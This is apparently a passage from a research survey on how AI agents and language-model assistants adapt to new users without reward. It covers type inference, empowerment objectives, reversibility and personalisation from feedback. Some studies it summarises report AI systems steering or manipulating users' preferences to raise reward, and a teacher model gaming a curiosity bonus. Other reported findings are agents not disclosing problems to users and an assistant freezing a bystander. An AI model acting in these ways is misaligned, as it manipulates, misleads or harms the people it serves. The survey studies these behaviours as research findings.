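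Once the agent has rejected its model of the user, Albrecht and colleagues suggest that it try other types or fall back on a default plan, such as the one with the best worst-case reward. When users vary, that plan is often to do nothing, so a policy with a small worst-case regret would usually be more helpful. Either fallback would make the agent less helpful if it was right about what the user wants and wrong only about how they move. For example, an agent that had correctly been bringing pears to someone who loves them would stop because that person takes odd detours to reach them.

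### Following a user who changes

A long record makes an agent slow to notice a change. Suppose an apple lover takes 100 steps at the usual rates, then develops an allergy and starts to behave like a pear lover. When the change happens, the odds in favour of "apple lover" are more than 10²³ to 1. At the average rate, the agent needs another 92 steps to return to even odds. If it had first met this person after the change, it would have needed only about five steps to become 95% sure of "pear lover".

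Bayes' rule breaks down when types are deterministic and the partner switches between them. If one type always plays A and another always plays B, a partner who plays both actions reduces the probability of both types to zero. Albrecht and colleagues examine an alternative that adds the probabilities of the observed actions instead of multiplying them. This works for a partner who switches but can fail for one who never changes. If the partner always plays A, and the agent also considers a type that plays A half of the time, the agent's probability for the correct type settles at two thirds.

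The *fixed-share* update, which Mark Herbster and Manfred Warmuth published in 1998, keeps the multiplication but stops the odds from becoming extreme. The agent revises its beliefs as usual, then takes a small fraction α of the total probability and divides it equally among all K types:

w_c ← (1 − α) · w̃_c + α/K

Here w̃_c is the probability of type c after the usual revision, and w_c is its probability after the sharing. With α = 0.01 and two types, neither probability can fall below 0.5%, so the odds never exceed 199 to 1. After the allergy, the agent returns to even odds within about nine steps, compared with 92 without sharing.

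But the agent also becomes easier to mislead. If the user takes five steps in a row away from the apples, perhaps to get around a fallen branch, those steps now outweigh any amount of earlier evidence that the user loves apples. A smaller α makes such errors rarer but makes it harder for the agent to follow real changes. The developer has to choose α before deployment, based on a guess about how often users change.

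*Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) applies this update to types found automatically. Its method, TALENTS, starts with recordings of artificial cooks playing *Overcooked*. A neural network turns each stretch of play into an embedding from which it can predict the cook's next few actions, and a clustering algorithm sorts the embeddings into groups, which serve as the types. The network can also generate actions in the style of any group, so it provides practice partners for a new agent, which learns a response to each group.

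During a game, the network predicts the partner's next action once for each group. The agent lowers each group's weight according to how wrong the prediction for that group was, applies the fixed-share step, and plays the response to the group with the highest weight.

The researchers tested TALENTS in kitchens with two recipes and a time limit on orders. The table shows average scores with 12 unfamiliar artificial partners. All three agents learned from the same Fictitious Co-Play population. GAMMA also practised with generated partners but did not sort them into types. The third agent practised directly with the population.

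| Kitchen | TALENTS | GAMMA | Trained directly with the population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 710 | 617 | 427 |
| Hallway | 636 | 538 | 366 |
| Ring | 596 | 395 | 289 |
| Forced Coordination | 34 | 38 | 56 |

TALENTS did worst in Forced Coordination, where the cooks have separate jobs. This is probably because an incompetent practice partner there leaves the agent with almost no reward to learn from.

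In another test, the researchers replaced the partner halfway through the game. A version of TALENTS without the fixed-share step failed to update its belief and earned less in the second half. In a study with 119 people, teams scored significantly higher with TALENTS than with either of the other two agents (p < 0.05). This study did not include the version without the fixed-share step, so it is unclear whether the benefit came from tracking changes during a game or from the learned types.

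The fixed-share update comes with a guarantee. Suppose that the game lasts T steps, there are N types, and the partner behaves like one type after another in at most m stretches. The agent's total prediction loss then exceeds that of the best sequence of types, chosen with hindsight, by at most an amount proportional to

√( T · (m ln N + m ln(T/m)) )

If changes are rare, the excess prediction error per step shrinks toward zero as the game goes on. The paper concludes that with a completely new partner, the agent does no worse than the best response to the most similar known strategy. The bound does not establish this, because it limits errors in predicting the partner rather than lost points. It also assumes that the partner would have acted the same way whatever the agent did.

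### Why no algorithm can cooperate with everyone

An agent's first moves can have lasting effects when its partner reacts to them. Albrecht and colleagues had an agent play 78 simple games against programs, some of which learned from its behaviour. The agent usually identified its partner's true type within 20 rounds. But its starting beliefs could still significantly affect its payoffs thousands of rounds later, because those beliefs had determined its opening moves and the partner had adapted to those moves.

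A fair measure of regret must therefore compare the agent's reward with what it would have earned by acting differently from the start. *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies* (Loftin and Oliehoek, 2022) proves that every learning algorithm has high regret of this kind with some partner, even if all partners are forgiving.

The result would be trivial if partners could be unforgiving, because a partner who stops cooperating after one wrong move defeats any agent that has to guess, as in the gold game. Loftin and Oliehoek therefore require partners to be *open-ended*, meaning that whenever the agent permanently commits to one of its basic strategies, its average payoff approaches a value that does not depend on what happened before.

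In the game they use for the proof, the agent and its partner each pick one of N actions in every round, and the agent earns 1 if the actions match. The agent knows these payoffs and lacks only knowledge of its partner. How the partner defeats it depends on the algorithm:

- If the algorithm eventually settles on one action, the partner acts at random until the agent has almost certainly settled. From then on, it matches only the action that the agent was least likely to settle on. The agent probably earns about 1/N per round, although committing to that other action would have earned 1.
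- If the algorithm never stops experimenting, the partner works out how long the agent is likely to stay with its current action and acts at random for that long. It would match the agent afterwards, but the agent has nearly always moved on by then, and again earns about 1/N.

An algorithm could also leave it to chance whether it ever settles. Covering this case weakens the result, but with three or more actions the agent's average payoff still falls short of the best fixed action's by at least

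½ · ((N − 2)/N − δ)²

where δ is a positive number that can be as small as desired. The shortfall is about 0.06 per round with three actions and 0.32 with ten, and it approaches 0.5 as N grows.

Users are unlikely to behave like the partner in this proof, who knows the agent's algorithm and keeps postponing cooperation until just after the agent gives up. If the algorithm settles randomly, a computer may not even be able to carry out the partner's strategy. Loftin and Oliehoek leave open whether some algorithm could succeed with every open-ended partner that a computer can imitate.

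The impossibility also disappears if the agent can judge any response within a fixed number of rounds, however long the game has already lasted. Known algorithms then do as well in the long run as the best fixed response. But this assumption excludes some ordinary partners, such as someone who responds to the agent's average behaviour so far. After 1,000 rounds of "left", that partner will need more than 1,000 rounds of "right" before changing sides.

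Loftin and Oliehoek would prefer to assume that partners adapt only in ways they expect to benefit from, or that they reason only a few levels deep about what the agent will do, but they do not provide an algorithm for either case. Their theorem does not rule out agents that work well with people, but any guarantee will require an assumption about how people adapt.

### Robots that lead and follow

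*Human-robot mutual adaptation in collaborative tasks* (Nikolaidis, Hsu and Srinivasa, 2017) assumes that people respond only to recent events and differ in how readily they follow a robot. For example, a person and a robot carrying a table can turn it clockwise or anticlockwise. If they try to turn it in different directions, the person may switch to the robot's direction at the next step. *Planning with Verbal Communication for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017) defines the person's inclination to switch as their *adaptability*, α.

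The robot treats α as a hidden type and infers it from how the person responds to disagreements. For example, half of all people might switch to the robot's way with probability 0.8 at each disagreement (α = 0.8), and the other half with probability 0.2 (α = 0.2). Someone who has held out twice then has a 94% chance of being in the stubborn half, and the robot can give way after losing only two steps. *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (2017) explains, for a robot arm that clears a table, that a robot that assumed α = 0 would always help people do things their own way, while one that assumed α = 1 would always insist on its own way.

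In experiments with people, teams did better with a robot that estimated how adaptable each person was than with one that simply adapted to the person, and people trusted it about as much. *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017) attributes the gain to the large number of people who adopted the robot's way. But in *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Human Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration*, Nikolaidis, Nath and colleagues (2017) found that teams did significantly better when the robot expected people to adapt only partly than when it expected them to adapt completely.

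These robots knew which way of doing the task was better, so a person who refused to switch was only slowing the team down. An agent that does not know its user's preferences can't assume that a refusal is only a delay. Someone who keeps turning the table clockwise may have a sore shoulder, and their resistance is then evidence about what they want.

### A robot that learned to steer people

*Learning Latent Representations to Co-Adapt to Humans* (Parekh and Losey, 2022) describes RILI, a method for training robots to take advantage of people's reactions over many rounds. One neural network summarises the person's strategy in each round, and a second summarises how that strategy changed over the last four rounds. A third uses these summaries to predict the person's next strategy. The robot then learns the actions that earn it the most reward in the long run, taking into account how those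 actions affect what the person does next.

In one study, 22 people played tag against RILI, a program that started with no experience of the game. In each round the person hid somewhere on a circle, and the program tried to reach them without seeing where they were. Over 15,000 rounds, RILI caught people 37% more often than an earlier method that assumes everyone reacts in the same way. Toward the end, people playing against RILI hid more often in the upper half of the circle, which was closer to the program's starting point, although nobody had programmed it to drive them there.

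In the other study, 11 people built towers beside a robot arm that tried to pick the same blocks as they did. The arm had practised with simulated people who copied its last choice, avoided it or ignored it. Over 30 rounds with each person, it matched the choices of 10 of the 11 people more often than the earlier method did. In a previous study, reported in *RILI* (2022), a robot arm learned within 35 rounds to pass blocks in ways that led people to build the correct tower, although the researchers had encouraged those people to react in particular ways.

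RILI would not work for an agent that receives no reward after deployment, because reward is one of its inputs. In both of Parekh and Losey's studies, the reward depended on the robot's distance from the person's hiding place or chosen block, so it indirectly revealed what the person had done.

Parekh and Losey also derive a bound for new users. They scale the robot's cost to lie between 0 and 1 and suppose that it has trained with N users drawn from some population. With probability at least 1 − δ, its average cost over the whole population is then at most

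(average cost with the N users) + √( (KL + ln(2√N/δ)) / (2N) )

KL measures how far the robot's learned summaries of people have moved from the standard distribution it started with. In simulations with 10 to 40 training partners, the actual cost stayed below this limit. The limit is fairly loose, since even with KL = 0 and δ = 0.05, the second term is 0.26 for 40 training partners and only falls to 0.06 with about 1,000.

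The bound avoids the impossibility result by averaging over a population instead of covering every possible partner, so a few users could still fare much worse than the average. It also requires new users to come from the same population as the training users. The robot arm trained with simulated people, so the bound does not cover its performance with real ones.

### Making the user easier to serve

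Steering the other player is a fair tactic in tag, but an assistant that steers its user may undermine its own purpose. Suppose a helper can reach apples more easily than pears, so it keeps offering apples. The user may take them because they are available. If the helper infers preferences as though it had no influence on the user, it will treat each apple taken as evidence of a growing preference for apples. A better model would treat accepting an offered apple as weaker evidence of preference than going out of one's way to pick one.

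The user may also really come to prefer apples. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this case as a decision process in which θ can change at every step and the agent's actions affect how it changes. In the paper's example, a system can show a user, Bob, conspiracy theories or do nothing. At first, Bob rates being shown one at −100. Seeing one turns him into a believer, who rates the next at +100. If the system stops, he returns to his original view.

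If each step is scored by Bob's values at that moment, the system loses 100 once and gains 100 at every later step. Over ten steps, it scores 800 by turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist, compared with 0 for leaving him alone. Regret measured by his new values would look low.

Judging every step by Bob's initial values removes the incentive to convert him. But if Bob already believes in conspiracy theories when he first uses the system, the best policy by those values is to keep showing them to him forever. Carroll and colleagues call this *lock-in*. An assistant that judges by initial values could also hold back a user whose values were about to change for the better.

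Planning less far ahead can help, since a system that looks only two steps ahead gains nothing by converting Bob. But Carroll and colleagues find that a short horizon can create other incentives for influence. They compare eight definitions of what the agent should aim for, and each either rewards some undesirable influence or is so cautious that the best policy in many situations is to do nothing. The mathematics alone can't determine whether influence is undesirable, because the same numbers could describe influence that most people would welcome, such as getting a reluctant pupil to enjoy music.

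An agent that receives no reward after deployment cannot learn from a new user's approval to steer that user's tastes, but it may have learned to steer users in training. If simulated users' tastes change in response to the agent and the reward depends on their latest tastes, training encourages the agent to make them easier to please. Developers can remove this incentive by giving simulated users fixed tastes, as Laidlaw and colleagues did with their blueprints, but the agent then gets no practice at helping people whose tastes change.

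## Can an agent help without guessing what the user wants?

An agent can help by increasing what its user can do, without inferring what they want. In the earlier example of a jar on a high shelf, the agent might watch its user for a year without learning whether they want the jar, but it could still put a stool under the shelf. The user can then take the jar if they want it, and otherwise loses only some floor space. The agent can also rely on defaults that require no knowledge of the individual: choosing actions it can undo, doing nothing when in doubt, and following norms that most people share.

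### Counting what a person can reach

*Empowerment* is the influence that a person's actions have over future states. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, took this measure from earlier work on robots and other agents and applied it to assistance. The empowerment of a person in state s is

E(s) = max I(A; S_T | s) = max [ H(S_T | s) − H(S_T | A, s) ]

A is the person's next T actions and S_T is the state that follows them. I is mutual information, the number of bits of information the actions give about the outcome. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The maximum is over all the ways the person could choose their actions. Empowerment is high when many outcomes are possible and the person's actions determine which one happens. On a floor so slippery that people end up in a random cell whatever they do, the two entropies are equal and empowerment is zero.

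If moves never fail, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of states the person can reach. Suppose two three-by-three rooms share a wall with a closed door in the middle, and the person stands beside the door in the left room. In three steps, with standing still allowed, they can reach all nine cells of that room, which gives log₂ 9, or about 3.17 bits. If the agent opens the door, the person can also reach seven cells of the right room, for a total of 16 cells, or 4 bits. A second door one cell further along the wall would add nothing, because the person can already reach, through the first door, every cell they could reach through the second in three steps.

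The agent does not need to know where the person wants to go, but it must know how they can move and what its own actions will change.

### Blocks, landings and kitchens

Du and colleagues first tested the idea with a simulated person trapped by blocks on a grid. The agent could move the blocks but could not see the person's goal. One agent increased the person's empowerment, while others inferred the goal from a list of candidates. The table shows 100 trials with the person starting in the centre, and its step counts exclude failed trials.

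| Agent | Person reached the goal | Average steps |
|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal from two candidates, one of them right | 100% | 2.57 |
| Infers the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 55% | 3.30 |
| Infers the goal, with every cell a candidate | 50% | 2.27 |
| Increases empowerment | 100% | 4.80 |
| Knows the goal | 100% | 1.91 |

The agents that inferred the person's goal failed when they moved a block onto the true goal. The person then waited beside the block and gave no further evidence, so the agents left it there until time ran out. An agent that increases the person's empowerment would move the block because the block restricts the person.

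In a second test, 20 people tried to land a simulated spacecraft with a copilot that could override their controls but could not see the landing site. The researchers approximated empowerment by simulating ten random flights from the current state and measuring how far apart they ended. Adding a small bonus for this spread to the copilot's reward raised successful landings from 17% to 33% (p < 0.0001). When the bonus was too large, the copilot hovered and prevented people from landing. The copilot kept receiving rewards for landings while people played, so the study supports adding empowerment to the reward rather than replacing the reward with it.

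Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, measured influence under the person's actual behaviour instead of the best possible behaviour. Their *effective empowerment* is

E(π_H, π_R) = E[ Σ_t γᵗ I(a_t; s⁺ | s_t) ]

Here π_H and π_R are the policies of the person and the agent, a_t is the person's action at step t, and s⁺ is a state some random number of steps later. The method learns two predictions of future states, one using the person's latest action and one without it. The agent's reward is higher when knowing the action improves the prediction. The agent can compute this reward from observation alone, so it remains available after deployment.

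Myers and colleagues prove that, for far-sighted agents, high effective empowerment guarantees a certain average reward for noisily rational people. The proof assumes that people's goals are spread evenly over all states, so the guarantee does not apply to any particular user. Someone who always takes the same action in the same state has zero effective empowerment, however successful they are, because their actions carry no information.

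Myers and colleagues tested their agent in *Overcooked* with a human proxy as the cook. In the Cramped Room kitchen, it scored 91, while an agent that inferred the reward scored 39 and one that moved at random scored 69. In the other two kitchens, the agent that inferred the reward did about as well as the random one, so outscoring it is weak evidence against inference in general. Myers and colleagues did not test their agent with real people.

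### A coding assistant that knows when to stop

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applied empowerment to a language model that suggests code while a programmer types. Writing predictable code gives the programmer little influence over the result, so the assistant should write that code and stop when the programmer has a real choice to make.

To create training examples, the researchers cut an existing program at a random point and had a language model estimate the probability of the code that came next. They kept the longest continuation whose probability stayed above a threshold. For example, if the next four pieces of code have probabilities of 0.98, 0.97, 0.95 and 0.4, then continuations of one, two, three and four pieces have probabilities of 0.98, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.36. With a threshold of 0.8, the assistant learns to write the first three pieces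 and leave the fourth to the programmer.

In a blind test, 18 people compared this assistant with an untrained version of the same model that could write at most 20 tokens (words or parts of words) at a time, and 78% said they would enjoy using the trained assistant more (p = 0.015). Participants accepted 8.1% of its suggestions and 6.2% of the untrained version's. But the trained assistant made fewer suggestions, about 208 per person compared with 333, so people accepted an average of roughly 17 from it and 21 from the untrained version. The trained assistant's main advantage was probably that it interrupted people less often with code they didn't want.

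The method needs no information about the program's purpose, but it still predicts what the programmer will type. It can also treat a choice as important because it is hard to predict, even when it rarely matters, such as the name of a variable.

### When more options do not help

Empowerment includes influence over things that nobody cares about. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) gives an example in which a robot can give a person either seven useless switches or help with four possible goals. With the switches, the person can flip one or none at each step, which allows 8³ = 512 different histories in three steps, or 9 bits of empowerment. With help, they can reach one of the four goals at any of the three steps, or none, which allows 13 histories, or 3.7 bits. A robot that maximises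 empowerment would therefore provide the switches, and the person would be unable to reach any of the goals.

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, measure a person's power by the goals they could achieve:

I = log₂ Σ_g C(g)^ζ

C(g) is the probability that the person would reach goal g if they pursued it, with a discount for delay. ζ is greater than 1, which gives more weight to goals they can reach reliably. With ζ = 2, four certain goals are worth 2 bits, while four goals with a 50% chance each are worth 0. The switches add nothing if no goal on the list concerns them. The agent therefore needs a list of what people might want, even though it doesn't need to know what this person wants.

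People can also have too many options to choose well. In Heitzig and Potham's model, a robot that faces a noisily rational person with consistency κ offers about (e^κ − 1)/(ζ − 1) options. At κ = 3 and ζ = 2, that is 19 options, from which the person would pick the one they wanted only about 53% of the time, compared with 95% from two. So the limit still allows menus that many people would find too long.

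Sometimes people want to give up options. Myers and colleagues mention a family that has fewer choices of holiday after having a child. An assistant that maximises options has a reason to stand in their way, though it should not. Heitzig and Potham reply that their robot would eventually carry out an order that closes off options, because otherwise the person could never reach the goal behind the order. This protects only people who tell the robot what they want.

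Helping one person can also restrict another. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) placed a user, a bystander and an assistant on a five-by-five grid with walls and boxes. The table shows how often an assistant that served only the user reduced the bystander's effective empowerment, compared with one that acted at random. Each row covers 100 random layouts.

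| What the assistant can do | Trained to empower the user | Trained to infer the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The researchers suspect that the assistant that inferred goals froze the bystander because it treated their movements as interference. For the most capable assistants, harm to the bystander is therefore a stronger objection to inferring the user's goal than to empowerment. Training an assistant to empower both people often helped the bystander, but it significantly reduced the user's reward. Heitzig and Potham's objective gives more weight to whoever has the least power. With its inequality setting at 1, a pair with 2 bits of power each scores 1 bit, while a pair with 4 bits and 0 bits scores slightly below zero.

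A user with a clear goal loses time with an empowerment agent. In Du and colleagues' grid, the person needed almost twice as many steps with this agent as with one that inferred the goal from a short, correct list. But a list that omits the true goal can cause a much longer delay. If a failed trial counts as 1,000 steps, the time limit, the empowerment agent is faster on average once the chance of such an omission exceeds about 0.5%. If someone can rescue the person after 20 steps, that chance has to exceed 27%. Heitzig and Potham suggest a compromise in which the agent weights each possible goal by its current belief that the user holds it.

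### Actions the agent can undo

An agent can often judge whether it can undo an action without knowing anything about its user. In the earlier fruit-fetching example, a helper with a 60% belief in "apples" earned 2 on average by bringing apples and 9 by asking first. Suppose it can now swap the wrong fruit for the right one, but doing so reduces the reward by 2. Bringing apples then earns 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 8 = 9.2 on average, slightly more than asking. If the penalty for swapping is above 2.5, asking is better. *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (2026) applies a similar rule: an agent can turn to a human before acting if undoing the action might exceed a set budget.

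Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, penalise an agent for making states unreachable that would have stayed reachable if it had done nothing. *Learning the Arrow of Time* (2019) describes training a second policy to return the environment to its starting state. If that policy is predicted to fail, the agent has probably done something irreversible.

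An undo command does not always restore what matters. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) points out that people may remember a public message after its author deletes it, and that restoring an old copy of a file can erase a colleague's later work. The user must also know that there is something to undo. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) tested language-model agents with tools that returned incomplete results. In one test with a reversible action, 12 agents acted, and 11 of them told the user about the problem in at most half of the runs in which they acted.

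An agent can also abandon a cautious default by inferring too much from a single instruction. In an example from *The Memory Trap* (2026), a user tells an agent to delete one small file without asking for confirmation. The agent then saves a note that this user prefers action over confirmation, "even for irreversible actions".

### Doing nothing when in doubt

If the benefit of the right help is g and the harm of the wrong help is h, an agent should act only when its probability of being right exceeds h/(g + h). This threshold is 50% if g and h are equal, and 91% if h is ten times g. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) argues that agents have more reason than chatbots to hold back, because a user can ignore a bad answer but may be unable to reverse an action.

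Doing nothing can still cause harm. A car that stops steering may leave the road, and Krakovna and colleagues suggest "following the road" as a better standard of inaction for such cases. On Du and colleagues' grid, a person surrounded by blocks stays trapped until the agent acts.

### Norms in place of individual preferences

A driver can give way properly without knowing who is crossing the road or where they are going. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human–AI coordination*, studied this with 96 people in a simple crossing game. One player controlled a pedestrian and the other a vehicle. Each started with 50 points, lost points for changing speed and gained 50 for crossing first. A collision left the vehicle's player with −100 points and the pedestrian's with −150.

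The researchers compared good and bad crossings in 3,456 games between people. In good crossings, it became clear early who would go first, one player claimed priority while the other yielded, and the player with the better starting position or speed usually went first. The researchers wrote these principles into the prompts of five language models. Because the models were too slow to play live, the researchers trained small networks to imitate one model's decisions and had those networks play with people.

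The two players' combined score was nearly four times as high with the norms as with a prompt that only described the game. It was also 51% higher than with a prompt to infer the other player's intent first, and 43% higher than for pairs of people. But it was only 12% higher than with a prompt that put avoiding collisions first, so most of the gain came from caution.

This supports using shared norms to decide who should go first. But both players' goals were known, and an instruction to infer intent is much weaker than the inference methods described earlier. The norms also came from one game, and people elsewhere may give way differently.

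### When to rely on each approach

Inferring a type works best when users want different things, the agent's list of types includes one that fits the new user, and the agent sees evidence before it has to commit. Increasing the user's options is better when that list is long or unreliable and one obstacle blocks many possible goals. This approach also requires the agent to leave the final choice to the user, as it does with the stool.

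Acting first and correcting later is better than waiting for a confident inference when mistakes are easy to undo and the user will notice them. Doing nothing is better when a mistake would be harmful and the user can manage alone. Following a shared norm is better when one exists for the situation and the agent has too little time to learn about the individual.

These alternatives do not help an agent choose between two meals when it can cook only one and the user cannot change it afterwards. To choose, the agent has to know something about what this user likes.

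## Do language-model assistants adapt to a new user without reward?

Language-model assistants can adapt to a new user without reward, mainly when the user tells them what to change. If someone writes "shorter, please", the next answer is usually shorter. Assistants are much worse at inferring preferences the user never states, and details about a user can lead them to agree with that user's mistakes.

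### Chat as a problem with a hidden user type

Developers train an assistant with rewards from human raters or from models that grade its answers. They then usually freeze its weights and release it to strangers who do not score its replies. *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes this setting as a POMDP. The visible part of the state is the conversation so far, the hidden part is the user's type, and an action is a whole reply. The type affects both how the user responds and which replies are good, just as θ does on the fruit grid.

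A language model writes each reply from its *context*, the text it receives as input. Even with frozen weights, it can therefore answer the same question differently after different conversations. An assistant that received only the latest question would be a stationary policy. Some assistants keep notes or a written profile of each user and add them to the context of later conversations.

Such a policy would suit many people badly. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) used a language model to summarise the preferences of 5,000 people from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. About 50% preferred long, informative answers, and 36% preferred concise ones. About 60% wanted expert-level answers, and 24% wanted beginner-level ones. They agreed more about tone, with 85% preferring a serious tone and only 5% a casual one, so a serious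 tone would suit most of them.

Chat differs from the fruit grid in two ways. Users can say what they want, but they often start a conversation with only a rough idea of it, so the assistant still has to infer a lot. A company can also train a later version of the assistant on its users' conversations, so the weights may not stay frozen for long.

### Training with simulated users

Standard training scores one reply at a time. This favours answering at once over asking a question that pays off three messages later. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, score each reply by the conversation it leads to:

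1. A simulated user receives a goal that the assistant cannot see, such as an article to write.
2. The assistant proposes several replies to the conversation so far.
3. For each reply, the simulated user and the assistant continue the conversation for a few turns.
4. The developers score these continuations, and their average score becomes the reward for the reply.
5. Training makes the replies with higher rewards more likely.

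The score of a conversation t with goal g is

R(t, g) = S(t, g) − min(λ · tokens, 1) + J(t)

S measures how close the result is to the goal, the middle term penalises conversations that take a long time to read and write, and J is another language model's rating of how engaging the conversation was.

Wu and colleagues trained a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, in this way and compared it with the original model instructed to ask clarifying questions. With simulated users who wanted a document, the trained model was rated 92 out of 100 for interactivity, compared with 62 for the original, but the document's textual overlap with the target was only 36.8, compared with 35.0. The trained model's accuracy on hard mathematics problems was 16.5%, compared with 12.5% for the original. In a study with 201 people who wrote documents with an assistant, the method raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time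 spent by 10.4%.

The simulated user in this method is a language model told to play a person, and such models tend to be more cooperative and orderly than people. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters by training copies of one assistant that differed only in the simulated user they practised with. One simulator was a language model told to role-play a user, and the other was the same model after further training on real users' messages from WildChat. The judges that supplied the reward could see the user's goal, but the assistant could not.

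The researchers then had 283 people write with two assistants side by side and choose the better reply at each turn. The assistant trained with the role-playing simulator won only 50.6% of its comparisons with the untrained assistant. The assistant trained with the more realistic simulator won 58.1% of its comparisons with the untrained assistant and 57.3% of those with the assistant trained with the role-playing simulator.

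The assistant trained with a role-playing simulator had partly adapted to that simulator, much as cooking agents trained by self-play learn conventions that fail with strangers. It scored 20 points out of 100 higher than the untrained assistant with its own simulator, but only 12 points higher with the realistic one. Using a larger model for the role-playing simulator did not significantly improve the assistant, though a larger model did help when the researchers also trained it on real messages.

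Wu and colleagues also used role-played users, and their assistant did better with real people. The two studies used different models and rewards. Wu and colleagues compared results with a known target when possible, so their assistant may have had less room to score well by pleasing the simulated user. Neither study shows that the assistant adapted to individual people, since an assistant that wrote better for everyone would have won the same comparisons.

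### A reward for learning about the user

Wan and colleagues train the assistant to find out whom it is talking to. After each exchange, a separate model reads the conversation and gives a probability for each possible user type. The developers chose the simulated user's type, so they can check how much probability the true type, u*, received. They add the improvement to the usual reward:

r = R + γφ(b′) − φ(b), with φ(b) = b(u*) − 1/|U|

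Here b and b′ are the beliefs before and after the exchange, and |U| is the number of types. Suppose there are two types and the assistant's first question raises the probability of the true one from 50% to 90%. With γ = 1, the assistant receives a bonus of 0.4 and then nothing more while the probability stays at 90%. A simpler bonus of φ(b′) at every turn would give it 0.4 each time, or 4 over ten turns. When Wan and colleagues tried a bonus of this kind, the assistant learned to prolong conversations.

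A curiosity bonus based on the change in φ leaves the best policy the same, according to a theorem that Wan and colleagues take from earlier work. The bonus makes that policy easier to find by rewarding a useful question immediately instead of at the end of the conversation.

In the main test, a simulated teacher taught simulated students, each with one of two learning styles, and a language model compared pairs of conversations. It judged the teacher trained with the bonus above to be better adapted to the student than a teacher trained without it in 75% of comparisons, but better in overall quality in only 40%. A version that rewarded improvement in the logarithm of the probability won 74% of comparisons on adaptation and 57.5% on quality.

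A bonus for certainty alone had a worse effect. The teacher earned this bonus when the separate model became more confident about the student's type, whether or not the model was right. The teacher then tried to make every student look like the hands-on type, and kept proposing hands-on activities to one who had asked for stories. Developers who know the true type in training can avoid this by rewarding only correct beliefs. But all the students were simulated and some announced their preferences, so the results are weak evidence about people whose type is harder to describe or discover.

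### Rephrasing and correction as evidence

People rarely rate a chatbot's answers, but they react to them. *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (2023) used rough signs of satisfaction, such as whether the user replied, how long the reply was and whether its tone was positive. *An Efficient Self-Learning Framework For Interactive Spoken Dialog Systems* (2024) reports that users of a voice assistant repeated or rephrased their request in about 15% of the interactions analysed, which helped the developers find speech recognition errors.

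Jin and colleagues found that in 26.5% of user messages in WildChat, the user tried again with some feedback, such as a correction or an added detail. In another 4.8%, the user repeated the request without feedback. Only 1.25% expressed praise or satisfaction, so an assistant that learned only from praise would learn very little.

A frozen model can use a correction for the rest of the conversation, because the correction is now in its context. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, use the same ability to change the weights. In their example, a user asks for a yes-or-no answer to whether water is wet, the model replies "YES, water is wet", and the user complains. The method shows the model the original question again along with the complaint, and checks how this changes the probability of each token in its original answer:

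A_i = log [ π(y_i | x, o, earlier tokens) / π(y_i | x, earlier tokens) ]

Here y_i is the token, x is the conversation before the answer and o is the user's next message. If the complaint reduces the probability of the comma after "YES" from 0.5 to 0.05, the comma's score is log 0.1, or about −2.3, and training makes the comma less likely. The word "YES" is as suitable as before, so it should score near zero. The calculation uses no reward. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that, under idealised assumptions about users and the model, the method raises the reward the user would have given.

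The researchers trained several small models on about 14,000 WildChat conversations. One of them, Qwen3-8B, improved from 49.3% to 51.9% on a test of general helpfulness and from 83.9% to 85.0% on a test of following instructions. These gains are small and concern users in general. To test adaptation to individuals, they used simulated users with distinct preferences. *Hypotheses-Guided Self Distillation for Continual Personalization* (2026) builds on a similar idea but also gives the model a list of current hypotheses about the user.

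Jin and colleagues instead learn from corrections by having a model rewrite the answer that the user objected to, then training the assistant to favour the rewrite over the original. Some of the feedback is harmful or contradicts what the user asked for earlier. Without filtering, the method raised the model's score in their user-based test by only 2.5 points, compared with 23.4 points when a reward model first removed poor examples. Although the conversations contained no explicit rewards, learning from them still depended heavily on a reward model that developers had trained elsewhere.

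### Memories and written profiles

A written profile lets an assistant adapt without new training. Jin and colleagues had a model summarise each of 100 users from their earlier conversations, then added the summary to the context when it answered that user's later messages. The table shows how often a language model preferred the new answers to ChatGPT's original ones. The last two rows are Jin and colleagues' own methods. One uses the rewrites described above, and the other rewards answers that suit a written profile of the user.

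| Training | Better suited to the user: no profile | Better suited to the user: profile | Better overall: no profile | Better overall: profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the starting model | 38.2% | 39.8% | 32.5% | 31.3% |
| Same reward for every user | 52.7% | 54.2% | 47.9% | 48.4% |
| Rewrites based on corrections | 54.6% | 62.5% | 52.0% | 54.9% |
| Reward based on a profile | 61.0% | 62.3% | 51.3% | 52.5% |

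The profile barely helped the starting model and helped most after training on rewrites, which gave the model practice in using profiles. In every row, the profile made the model slightly worse at following the user's request. The judge assessed what suited each user from its own summary of the same history, so the table measures how well two models' interpretations of each user agree. Ten people compared answers for a sample of messages and preferred each of Jin and colleagues' two methods to the starting model more than 70% of the time, but they were judging for other users.

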